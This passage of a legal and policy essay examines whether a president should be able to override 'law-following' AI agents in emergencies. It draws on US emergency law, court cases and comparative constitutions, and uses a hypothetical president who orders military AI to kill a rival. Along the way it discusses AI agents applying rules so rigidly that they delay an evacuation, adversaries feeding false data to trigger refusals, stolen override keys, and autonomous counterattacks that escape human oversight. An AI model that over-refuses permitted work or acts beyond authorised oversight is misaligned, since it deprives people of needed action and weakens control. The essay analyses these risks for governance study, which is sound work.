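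The Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a majority vote in each chamber, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court removed that safeguard in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case. Immigration officials had suspended the deportation of a student who overstayed his visa, but the House of Representatives used a power in the immigration law to cancel the suspension. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

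The Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in INS v. Chadha invalidated the National Emergencies Act's original method of ending emergencies. In 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which a president can veto. As the Niskanen Center points out, this raised the threshold for ending an emergency over a president's objection from a simple majority to two-thirds of both chambers. If every member votes, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators instead of 218 and 51. A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators, even if everyone else in Congress wants to end it.

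In 2019, after Congress refused to give Donald Trump the money he wanted for a border wall, he declared an emergency to get it. Goitein quotes him admitting, "I didn't need to do this." The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41, with twelve Republicans in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution.

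Party leaders can also prevent a vote. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) describes a review that Congress is supposed to hold every six months and fast-track procedures that are supposed to let a simple majority reach a final vote. The fast track depends on deadlines counted in calendar days. In March 2025 the Republican majority in the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against Trump's tariff emergencies, so the deadlines never arrived. In February 2026 a few Republicans helped Democrats defeat an attempt to keep blocking these votes. The House then voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

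### How many emergencies there are

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations from November 1979 to 24 June 2026. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) added another on 26 August. About 50 are in force. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number at 48, and The Fulcrum puts it above 50. Counting them is difficult because presidents have left the status of some unclear. For example, the Brennan Center found no sign that anyone had ended or renewed the critical minerals emergency Trump declared in 2020.

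The oldest emergency on the list dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, and presidents have renewed it since. Another emergency concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late. A law-following agent that checked the dates would have stopped using that emergency's powers until the president declared it again.

Most of these emergencies support sanctions on foreigners, which Congress has largely accepted as a normal tool of foreign policy. But presidents have begun to use declarations to get around Congress on domestic matters. Goitein, who works for the Brennan Center and favours tighter limits, counts nine declarations in the first eight months of Trump's second term, compared with eleven in Biden's four years. She also describes Trump's threat to use an emergency declaration to keep control of Washington's police past a 30-day statutory limit.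 None of the 137 provisions gives a president authority over that force, so a law-following agent should refuse to treat such a declaration as permission.

Rozenshtein expects AI to make emergencies more frequent and harder to end. In his example, a foreign power uses AI to attack the electricity grid, banks and water systems. Within hours the president invokes emergency powers, and AI systems begin to monitor network traffic and screen financial transactions. The attack is over in two days, but the monitoring continues. The president's AI systems might also assess the threat and so help decide whether there is an emergency. Law-following agents would not prevent any of this if the statutes allowed it.

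### The tariff ruling

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions and "regulate" imports, among other measures. In 2025 Trump used it to impose tariffs on goods from almost every country. He changed the tariffs often, and within about ten weeks the total rate on most Chinese goods had reached 145%.

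On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act authorises no tariffs. The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that Congress does not normally include a power to tax when it grants a power to "regulate". When Congress does let presidents set tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and often limits the rate and duration.

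The six justices disagreed about the rest of the reasoning. Chief Justice Roberts and two others applied the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it delegates a major power, and they refused to make an exception for emergencies. Roberts objected that, on the government's reading, a president could gain the power by making a declaration that no court could review, and only a veto-proof majority in Congress could stop him. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) explains that the other three reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. The dissenters thought the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

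The ruling makes it harder for a president to claim that an old emergency law authorizes an AI override. If Palmer argued that a power to "regulate" transactions let her release AI agents from the criminal code, most of the justices would probably reject the argument. A proposal in the Yale Journal on Regulation would add a further safeguard by requiring courts to presume that a broad emergency law grants no new power over a matter that a more specific law already covers. Under that presumption, if Congress passed a statute with strict conditions for AI overrides, a president could not avoid them by declaring an emergency.

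But the ruling concerned a power that belongs to Congress alone in peacetime. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Justice Neil Gorsuch's reasoning depends on whether the president is using a power delegated by Congress or one that comes directly from the Constitution. Palmer would say that her orders to military AI rest on her own authority as commander in chief, and *Learning Resources* would help much less against that claim.

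The ruling also came late, after the government had collected more than $130 billion, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. A law-following customs agent might well have collected the money too, because the legal question was hard enough that four of the eleven appeals court judges had sided with Trump.

Within hours of the ruling, Trump imposed new tariffs under a trade law that limits them to 15% and 150 days. The delegation he had relied on before had no cap or deadline. The emergency declaration survived the ruling, and he renewed it in March.

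### The 2001 authorization of force

Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those who "he determines" had planned, carried out or aided the attacks, or had harboured those responsible. The House approved the resolution by 420 votes to one and the Senate by 98 to none. Congress set no end date and named no country or organisation.

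Presidents then extended the 2001 law to groups that Congress had not considered. They argued that it covered "associated forces" of al-Qaeda, including al-Shabaab in Somalia. In 2014 Barack Obama's administration applied it to Islamic State, which had broken with al-Qaeda and was fighting it. In December 2025 Congress repealed two old authorizations for war in Iraq but left the 2001 law in place.

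In September 2011 an American drone in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen whom the government considered a leader of al-Qaeda's branch there. No court had tried him. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had secretly concluded that the 2001 law allowed the killing, and that the federal ban on murdering Americans abroad therefore did not apply. The evidence against Awlaki was much stronger than anything Palmer could produce against Stephens. But the steps would be the same: the legislature votes in public, the executive secretly decides years later who fits the description, and that person is killed.

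For a law-following agent asked to plan such a strike, citing the ban on murder would not be enough, because Congress had authorised some killings. The agent would have to decide whether the law covered this target, and the executive would control most of the evidence. Its decision would depend heavily on the law's wording. Tom Daschle, who led the Senate in 2001, later wrote that the White House asked just before the vote to add "in the United States" to the places where the president could use force. Senators refused. Palmer's agents could cite that refusal when she ordered them to attack a bus in Michigan.

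### Waivers in laws on AI

Congress has begun to legislate on military AI, mostly by stating policies and asking for reports. The defense authorization act that President Biden signed in December 2024 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires human action. The act also requires yearly reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Defense Department approves and deploys. Neither provision needs a waiver clause, because neither bars the department from using a particular system.

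A law that did forbid something would probably include a waiver, and the law's effect would depend heavily on the waiver's terms. In the Jerusalem Embassy Act of 1995, Congress called for the US embassy in Israel to move to Jerusalem by 1999 and threatened to withhold part of the State Department's building budget if it didn't. But the act let the president suspend the penalty for six months at a time to protect national security interests, and it set no limit on renewals. Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama renewed the suspension every six months, and the embassy moved only in 2018, after President Trump decided to move it.

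If Congress let a president suspend the legal constraint on military AI on the same terms, the constraint would last only as long as the president wanted it. A safer clause would cover a single named act, expire after a few days and require a vote for renewal. The clause would also have to work when officials do nothing. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill described in Asterisk, offers a useful model. It would let an AI worker who suffers retaliation go to federal court if the Labor Department has not decided the case within 180 days. A law on AI overrides could likewise let a complaint go to court automatically if the executive delays acting on it.

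### When parliament declares the emergency

German law makes an emergency hard to start and easy to end. The constitution allows a state of defence only if armed forces attack the country or are about to. The Bundestag, the elected chamber, must agree by two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of all its members, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, must consent. If the Bundestag cannot meet in time, a committee of 48 members of the two chambers decides instead. If an attack begins before the Bundestag or the committee can act, the state of defence starts automatically.

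The two chambers can end it at any time by ordinary majorities, and nobody can veto their decision. The constitutional court keeps working throughout. Germany has never used these rules, which date from 1968, so nobody knows how well they would work in a war.

In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that change almost any statute, but not the Human Rights Act or the emergency law itself. The regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers may make new ones. A law-following agent would have to obey valid regulations even before Parliament had voted on them.

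The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter system in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The president could act alone for only a week or two. Congress could then approve the emergency for two or three months by a simple majority. Each further two-month extension would need a larger majority, first 60%, then 70% and then 80%. Opposition members would hold most seats on the committees that oversee the emergency.

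The table compares these rules for a chamber of 100 members in which the leader's party has 55 seats and always supports the leader.

| Rule for continuing or approving an emergency | Votes the leader needs | Votes needed from other parties |
|---|---|---|
| US law since 1985 (enough to sustain a veto) | 34 | 0 |
| Simple majority | 51 | 0 |
| Ackerman, first extension | 60 | 5 |
| German state of defence (approval) | 67 | 12 |
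| Ackerman, second extension | 70 | 15 |
| Ackerman, later extensions | 80 | 25 |

Ackerman's plan guards well against a president who relies on a loyal party. It is weaker in a panic, when legislators of all parties may vote together. The 2001 authorization would have passed even his 80% test. To address this, he would make Congress vote again every two months, by which time fear may have faded. But under the 80% test, 21 members out of 100 could end measures that a long and real emergency still required.

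More modest proposals would only shift the burden of winning a majority from those who want to end an emergency to the president who wants to keep it. The president would need a majority in both chambers, and a hostile majority in either could end the emergency by doing nothing. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) describes a version of the ARTICLE ONE Act under which an emergency would expire after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), in a text dated June, would also end an emergency after a year unless the president renewed it and Congress enacted a resolution of approval. POGO, a group that monitors the government, wants the same renewal rule for existing emergencies. None of the earlier versions of the act became law.

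### The Enabling Act of 1933

The best-known example of a legislature giving away its power is the German Enabling Act of March 1933. It let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. It needed a two-thirds majority and passed by 444 votes to 94.

The vote was not free. An emergency decree had suspended basic rights after a fire at the parliament building in February. The police had arrested many of the 81 Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and Nazi stormtroopers stood in and around the hall. Only the Social Democrats voted against the bill. Even if every Communist and every missing Social Democrat had also voted against it, the bill would still have received about 69% of the vote, enough to pass. Hitler and his allies held only a little over half the seats, so he needed the Catholic Centre Party, which he won over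 with promises and threats.

A law-following agent in Hitler's government would therefore have faced an act that parliament had passed with the required majority and that most German lawyers treated as valid. It might have objected that the arrests made the vote invalid. If it had accepted the vote, it would have had little basis for refusing to follow the laws the cabinet then enacted. Law-following AI cannot protect people from a legal system that has come to serve the leader, unless the law contains limits that the legislature cannot change.

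Germany's postwar constitution tries to limit what the legislature can authorize. Any law that lets ministers make regulations must specify the content, purpose and scope of the power. No majority, however large, may amend the constitution to abolish its basic commitment to human dignity or democracy. An AI agent that followed this constitution could reject a new Enabling Act on legal grounds, without needing moral values of its own.

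### Excusing an act afterwards

Between 30 June and 2 July 1934, Hitler had his forces murder at least 85 people, including his predecessor as chancellor, Kurt von Schleicher. Nobody had to authorise the killings beforehand, because on 3 July the cabinet used its power under the Enabling Act to pass a one-sentence law that declared them lawful as self-defence by the state.

Democracies also pass laws that excuse past conduct, usually in a less extreme form. Several US telephone companies had helped the National Security Agency with the warrantless surveillance that began in 2001, and customers sued them in about 40 lawsuits. In July 2008 Congress told judges to dismiss such a suit if the attorney general certified, for example, that the government had assured the company in writing that the programme was lawful and authorised by the president. The Senate passed the law by 69 votes to 28,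 even though Democrats controlled both chambers and the president, George W. Bush, was a Republican. An appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

Supporters of the 2008 law argued that the companies had acted in good faith after a terrible attack, and that the government should answer for its own programme. This argument has some force, because the companies could not easily check what officials told them. But Qwest, a smaller company, had refused to hand over its customers' records without a court order. By protecting its rivals from liability for complying, the law gave companies less reason to refuse similar requests in future.

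A law-following agent should not treat a likely amnesty as permission, just as it should not treat a promised pardon as permission. But an amnesty would help the person who used an override. If Palmer had to sign a record before overriding her agents, the record would deter her less if she expected a friendly Congress to excuse her later.

### When the president's party controls Congress

A rule that only legislatures may authorise exceptions depends on legislators defending their own powers. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that American politicians mostly compete as parties, so Congress restrains a president far more when the other party controls it. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise describe Congress as driven by partisanship. Trump's Republicans went into the November 2026 elections with majorities in both chambers, according to Business Today's *Energy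 security move*.

The danger is greatest when a friendly Congress permanently delegates the override power. Suppose Palmer's party narrowly controls both chambers and gives her the power to release AI agents from legal constraints during a national emergency. If the opposition wins both chambers two years later and votes to repeal that power, she can veto the repeal. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to take back a power it granted by simple majority. Congress can prevent this by giving every such power an expiry date, after which the president needs a new vote to keep it.

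A supermajority rule would help less than it seems to, because Congress cannot bind its successors. If a statute required 60% of each chamber to approve an override, a later Congress could change it by a simple majority, with the president's signature. The Senate's rules let 41 members block most bills, but a majority can change those rules too. Germany's two-thirds requirement is stronger because it is in the constitution.

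Even so, party control doesn't give a president every vote. If Palmer's party held 220 of the 435 seats in the House and the opposition stayed united, three members of her own party could defeat a bill. Members who voted for it would have to explain their votes to their constituents, whereas a defense secretary could approve an override in secret. Legislation also takes time, and Palmer has only until Tuesday.

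Months before trying to have Stephens killed, the president might ask Congress for a law that lets military AI attack "terrorists whom the president identifies", without naming him. Members of her party might vote for it in good faith, with real terrorists in mind. A law-following agent would then have to decide whether Stephens counted as a terrorist under the law just because the president said he was one. A rule that leaves exceptions to the legislature protects him only if the legislature does not let the president decide who counts as a terrorist.

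## The case for an executive override in emergencies

Legislatures can't foresee every crisis, and courts rule only when somebody brings a case. If an enemy attacked in a way that no statute covered, a law-following agent might refuse an order needed to save the country. Defenders of executive power were making this kind of argument long before AI.

### Locke, Hamilton, and Posner and Vermeule

The English philosopher John Locke made the classic case for such a power in *Concerning Civil Government*, published in the year Parliament ended the king's power to set laws aside. He thought legislatures were usually too large, and therefore "too slow for the dispatch requisite to execution". He argued that a ruler needed a power, which he called prerogative, to act for the public good without the law's direction, and sometimes against it. One of his examples is pulling down an innocent man's house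 to stop a fire from spreading.

Locke conceded that no judge on earth could settle a dispute between a people and a ruler who abused prerogative, so the people could only resist. He also warned that good princes could endanger liberty more than bad ones, because people let them stretch their powers, which worse successors then claimed as a right.

In *Federalist* No. 70 (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended having a single president instead of an executive council. He wrote that one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than a group, and that voters can more easily tell whom to blame. He did not argue that the president could break statutes.

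The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make the modern case in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in an emergency, as they usually have, because officials know more about the threat than judges do and delay does more harm than in normal times. Posner and Vermeule doubt that fear makes governments systematically overreact, or that emergency powers accumulate from one crisis to the next. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they add that law barely restrains modern presidents, but elections and public opinion do.

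Posner and Vermeule's argument supports an override less than it first appears to. When a court defers to the executive on a doubtful question, it treats the executive's act as lawful, so a law-following agent could carry it out without an override. The political restraint they rely on also works only if voters learn what the president did, and President Palmer acts in secret.

The law also now provides for Locke's example. In 1849 John Geary, the chief magistrate of San Francisco, had a house blown up to stop a fire. The owner sued, and in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853) California's supreme court ruled that necessity justified the destruction. An AI agent in Geary's position could have given the same order without an override. The case for an override must therefore rest on emergencies that the law's exceptions do not cover.

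### What AI adds to the argument

The most obvious addition is speed. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign military AI probing the control systems of the US east coast's electricity grid at 3:47 a.m. An American system detects the probe within 30 milliseconds and judges it 99.7% likely to be reconnaissance for an attack. In less than a second, it rejects milder responses and chooses to counterattack, using authority that officials delegated in advance. Within three minutes of the probe, it has disabled the foreign country's air defences and destabilised its power grid. An officer learns of the operation at 3:51, and the president hears about it at breakfast.

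Rozenshtein tells the story as a warning about operations that escape oversight, but someone could also use it to argue that no agent should have to wait for a court. It does not support a presidential override, however, because nobody could have woken the president, briefed her and obtained a decision in three minutes. An override that worked at that speed would have to be on all the time, with software deciding when to use it, which would make the agents in that field permanent henchmen.

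Agents will also misread the law. O'Keefe et al. (2025) report that on one standard legal test GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time but recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. Newer models do better, but past cases give an agent the least guidance in an unprecedented crisis. Rigid compliance could cause trouble even when the agent understands the law perfectly. According to Lawfare's record of the Cambridge workshop, automated compliance can give force to rules that officials rarely enforce and that legislators never meant to apply so strictly. An agent might delay an evacuation over a data-protection rule that any human official would have ignored. A legislature can reduce this risk without an override by choosing which laws agents must follow, as O'Keefe et al. suggest.

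In their 2026 essay, O'Keefe and colleagues ask how anyone could be confident that an adversary would not exploit the fact that military AI follows the law. For example, an enemy could feed an agent false data showing that a missile battery is a hospital, so that it refuses to attack. A commander with an override could order the attack anyway, but could also correct the agent's facts, as with any other mistaken refusal. The override is itself a target, because an enemy who stole the key could make the government's law-following agents carry out illegal orders.

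Foreign rivals may also use AI without legal limits. O'Keefe et al. think the most significant objection to their proposal may be that testing agents before deployment would slow the government's adoption of AI. That is a good reason to make the tests quick, but a weaker reason for an override, which an official would use after deployment. A rival's lawlessness matters most where breaking the law brings a military advantage, and American forces already follow the law of war against enemies who do not. Rozenshtein warns that competition with China could become a permanent emergency that officials cite to avoid every delay.

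The last argument appeals to democracy. In conversation with Rozenshtein, Goldsmith pointed out that voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy, and asked why presidential control of an AI constrained by law would amount to dictatorship. Rozenshtein answered that the question assumes a constraint nobody yet knows how to guarantee. He also suggested imagining the same power in the hands of the other party's president. In his view, a balance between the president, Congress and the civil service may express what voters want better than the president alone does.

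Goldsmith's argument is a strong defence of agents that carry out an elected president's lawful policies, but it can't justify an override, because an override removes the legal constraint the argument depends on.

### Whether Congress can bind the commander in chief

A president might claim that the Constitution already gives her an override, whatever Congress has enacted. The leading case on such claims is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

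On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills because he feared that an imminent steelworkers' strike would leave the troops short of weapons. No statute authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected such a power for labour disputes. Truman relied on his constitutional powers as president and commander in chief. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. He gave the mills back, and the workers then struck for 53 days.

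Courts now rely most on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts into three categories.

1. When Congress has authorised an act, the president's power is at its greatest.
2. When Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the answer may depend on events as much as on legal theory.
3. When the act conflicts with the will of Congress, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb". The president can succeed only by showing that the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

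If a statute gave the president an override, her use of it would fall in the first category, though the Constitution would still limit what she could order. If Congress had not legislated on government AI, her claim to control its settings would fall in the second. If Congress required military AI agents to follow the law and provided no override, a president who installed one would be in the third.

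A president's best argument for an override that Congress has forbidden would be that Congress may not direct a battle. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), Chief Justice Salmon Chase and three colleagues wrote that Congress could not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". If an AI agent wrongly decided that a bridge was a protected site and refused to bomb it while enemy tanks were crossing, the president could fairly object that Congress had given software a veto over military orders. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, the passport case, the Court accepted that a president can sometimes win in the third category, where the president acts against the will of Congress.

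Congress has a strong answer, because the Constitution gives it the power to make rules "for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court made a navy captain, George Little, pay damages for seizing a ship sailing from a French port. He had followed the executive's instructions, but Congress had authorised seizures only of ships sailing to French ports. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Court held that President George W. Bush could not try prisoners at Guantánamo Bay by military commissions that broke rules Congress had set. The legal scholars David Barron and Martin Lederman studied the history in 2008 and found little early support for a general presidential power to disregard statutes on the conduct of war.

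So Congress has a strong constitutional case for making agents refuse murder, torture and other acts that the law already forbids soldiers to commit, but a weaker one for letting agents veto lawful tactics. At most, the Constitution might require some way to correct an agent during a military campaign, and Palmer's order to kill a rival in Michigan has nothing to do with one.

A president with a weak argument may still win in court. Rozenshtein observes that courts have usually deferred to claims of emergency, and he treats *Youngstown* as an exception. One of his examples of deference is *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Supreme Court upheld an order excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The Court said in 2018 that the decision had been gravely wrong.

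Justice Jackson had defended broad presidential powers as Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, but in *Youngstown* he thought the framers had probably left out a general emergency power on purpose. They knew about emergencies, he wrote, and probably suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies."

### How quickly each branch can act

Locke and Hamilton assumed that one person acts faster than an assembly. The record partly supports them, but it also shows that a president can be far too slow to respond to an attack that lasts minutes.

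| Event | Began | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, a computer worm, infects about 90% of vulnerable machines | 25 January 2003 | Same day | About 10 minutes |
| Judge in a Kansas county signs a search warrant by email | Practice described in 2013 | Same day | Under 15 minutes |
| White House authorises fighters to shoot down hijacked aircraft | First crash, 8:46 a.m., 11 September 2001 | After 10:10 a.m. | About 85 minutes |
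| Judge blocks deportations under the first Trump travel ban | 27 January 2017 | 28 January 2017 | A little over a day |
| Congress passes the authorization of force | 11 September 2001 | 14 September 2001 (signed on the 18th) | 3 days (7 to signature) |
| District judge blocks the steel seizure | 8 April 1952 | 29 April 1952 | 21 days |
| Supreme Court decides *Youngstown* | 8 April 1952 | 2 June 1952 | 55 days |

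The *Youngstown* figure exaggerates how slow courts are in an emergency. A judge heard the steel companies' first request to block the seizure the day after it happened and refused, so no court order stopped Truman for the first three weeks. A judge can answer an executive's request for permission in minutes if a statute allows it and the request is simple.

On 11 September the executive had every advantage Hamilton described, including a single chain of command. Vice President Dick Cheney ordered hijacked aircraft shot down after the last one had crashed at 10:03, and commanders did not pass the order on to the fighter pilots over Washington. The people involved failed because they lacked information and their phone connections kept dropping, not because they were careless.

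An override helps most in a crisis that lasts several hours, when the president has time to decide but Congress does not. In a ten-minute attack, only instructions that officials gave beforehand can matter. If a crisis lasts for weeks, a court can usually rule and Congress can legislate if it wants to.

### Which responses to a cyberattack would be illegal

Even in those hours, an override is useful only if the best response is illegal, and most responses to a cyberattack are legal. A government agency may disconnect its own machines, block hostile traffic, install patches and restore data from backups. Private companies can do the same on their own networks. A law-following agent could take all these steps in milliseconds.

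Responding inside someone else's network raises more legal questions, but Congress has answered many of them. The federal law against hacking exempts authorised protective and intelligence work by government agencies. In 2018 Congress allowed the president and the defense secretary to order "appropriate and proportional" action in foreign networks against ongoing attack campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Lawyers from nearly every school of thought also accept that a president may repel a sudden attack without waiting for Congress.

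Officials sometimes need a court's permission to act on private computers in the United States. In April 2021 a court in Texas allowed the FBI to delete malicious code from hundreds of private email servers before telling their owners. The Fourth Amendment allows officials to act without a warrant when an emergency threatens life and there is no time to get one.

In Rozenshtein's story, damaging the foreign power grid is the part of the response most likely to be illegal. The other side had only probed a system, and hospitals and homes would have lost electricity. A law-following agent could have blocked the probe and strengthened the American grid while refusing to damage the foreign one, and that refusal might have prevented a war.

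Some emergencies will still fit no exception. The government might need to take over a private data centre whose owner refuses to cooperate, much as Truman wanted control of the steel mills. Congress can reduce the number of such cases by authorising particular responses in advance, with limits that an agent can check. Agents can act on these authorisations faster than a president can make a decision. But Congress can't cover every emergency this way, and the ones it can't cover are the best case for an override.

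### Ordering people to act and answer for it

Opponents of an override can reply that the executive does not need one even in an emergency, because people can still act when a law-following AI agent refuses. An official who believes that the country's survival requires an illegal act can do it personally, or ask other people to, and accept the consequences.

In June 1807, while Congress was away, a British warship fired on the American frigate *Chesapeake*. President Thomas Jefferson bought military supplies without an appropriation, told Congress when it met in October, and asked it to approve the spending, which it did. He defended such conduct in an 1810 letter to John Colvin, a newspaper editor, writing that obeying the written law was a high duty of a good citizen but not the highest. Jefferson thought an officer who broke the law to save the country did right, but he did not claim that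 necessity made the act legal, and he thought the officer had to risk the judgment of those who could punish him.

Oren Gross turned this idea into a three-step theory, which he calls the extra-legal measures model, in *Chaos and Rules* (2003).

1. An official decides that protecting the public requires breaking the law.
2. The official openly admits what was done and why.
3. The public, acting through legislators, jurors and voters, decides whether to ratify the act or punish it.

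The public might ratify the act by re-electing the official, passing an indemnity law or acquitting at trial, or it might reject the act through prosecution, damages or impeachment. Because officials cannot know which it will choose, Gross expects them to act only in real danger. He also thinks the model protects the law better than stretching the law to cover emergency measures would. If courts declare such a measure legal, later governments can cite the ruling, whereas an admitted violation sets no such precedent.

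Captain Little's case came close to this pattern. He obeyed an unlawful instruction, and a court made him pay damages. Congress reimbursed him from public funds in 1807, but nobody had rewritten the law to excuse his mistake.

The model fits law-following AI well because the agent keeps refusing, the act stays illegal, and a person takes responsibility. Palmer would gain nothing from the model, because it requires her to announce that she had killed Stephens. She would also need people to do the killing, and any of them could refuse or warn Stephens.

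Critics of Gross doubt that officials will admit what they did, or that a frightened public will judge them fairly. The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus objects that inviting officials to act outside the law may weaken their respect for it. The threat of punishment is also weaker than it was for Little, because a modern president can rely on immunity, offer pardons and hope for a later amnesty. These weaknesses matter less than they would for an override, because people who fear the act won't be ratified can refuse to take part.

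### When too few people are left to act

The human fallback works only while people can still do the job. It already fails for an attack that lasts a few minutes, and automation will gradually make it fail in other cases. According to Rozenshtein, Project Maven, a Defense Department programme that uses AI to analyse video, lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000. If the software refused an order, those 20 people could do about 1% of the work by hand, and some of them might never have learned to do it without the software.

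Responsibility also becomes hard to assign. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes registering each agent and recording the acts it may take, says government agents now act too fast and too often for any accountable official to review each act. An official might accept blame for 50,000 decisions without having understood any of them.

A calculation shows how automation changes the argument. Let *e* be the yearly chance of an emergency in which an illegal act would prevent great harm, *f* the chance that people could not carry out the act in time, and *B* the harm the act would prevent. Let *a* be the yearly chance that the executive abuses an override, and *A* the harm the abuse would do. The override is worth having only if *efB* exceeds *aA*.

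Suppose *e* is 5% and *a* is 1%. While people can still handle nine emergencies in ten, *f* is 10%, and the override is worthwhile only if the emergency would do more than twice as much harm as the abuse. If automation raises *f* to 80%, the override is worthwhile if the emergency would do more than a quarter as much harm as the abuse. But automation also makes abuse easier, because a president needs fewer willing people. If *a* also rose to 8%, the emergency would again have to do more than twice as much harm. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. They show that the loss of human staff does not by itself justify an override, because it increases both the need for an override and the risk of abuse.

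A government could instead keep enough trained people to carry out its most urgent tasks, with weapons and software that people operate directly. The US Naval Academy set a modest precedent in 2015, when it resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars in case an enemy disabled satellite navigation. Such a reserve would be expensive. It should require many people to act together, so that a president could not use it to seize power with a handful of loyalists.

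O'Keefe et al. quote a related suggestion from *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might develop. In a truly ambiguous constitutional crisis, military AI could sit out the dispute and leave it to "the human military". This assumes that there will still be a human military large enough to handle it.

### Evidence from other countries

No country has yet tested an AI override, but about nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared the results of giving leaders emergency powers. If Locke was right, countries that give their executives more power in an emergency should cope with disasters better.

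Bjørnskov and Voigt found, by contrast, that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in natural disasters, even after they accounted for the disasters' severity. They had not expected this, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. Basic human rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

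One of their results does support Hamilton. Presidential democracies saved more lives in natural disasters than parliamentary democracies or autocracies did. A single elected executive may therefore help in a crisis, even though extra emergency powers do not seem to.

Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), a study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, found that democracies were 75% more likely to decline during a state of emergency. The emergency may not have caused the decline, because a leader who already wants more power has a reason to declare one, and a severe crisis can damage a democracy by itself.

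Bjørnskov and Voigt's comparison has similar limits. Countries with a history of disorder may write stronger emergency powers into their constitutions and also be worse at disaster relief. An earthquake also differs from a cyberattack in that rescuers seldom need to break the law. Still, the evidence gives little support to override defenders' prediction that more executive power will save lives. The finding about easy declarations is the most relevant to the design of an override, because a president acting alone could invoke one more quickly and quietly than almost any emergency power in these constitutions.
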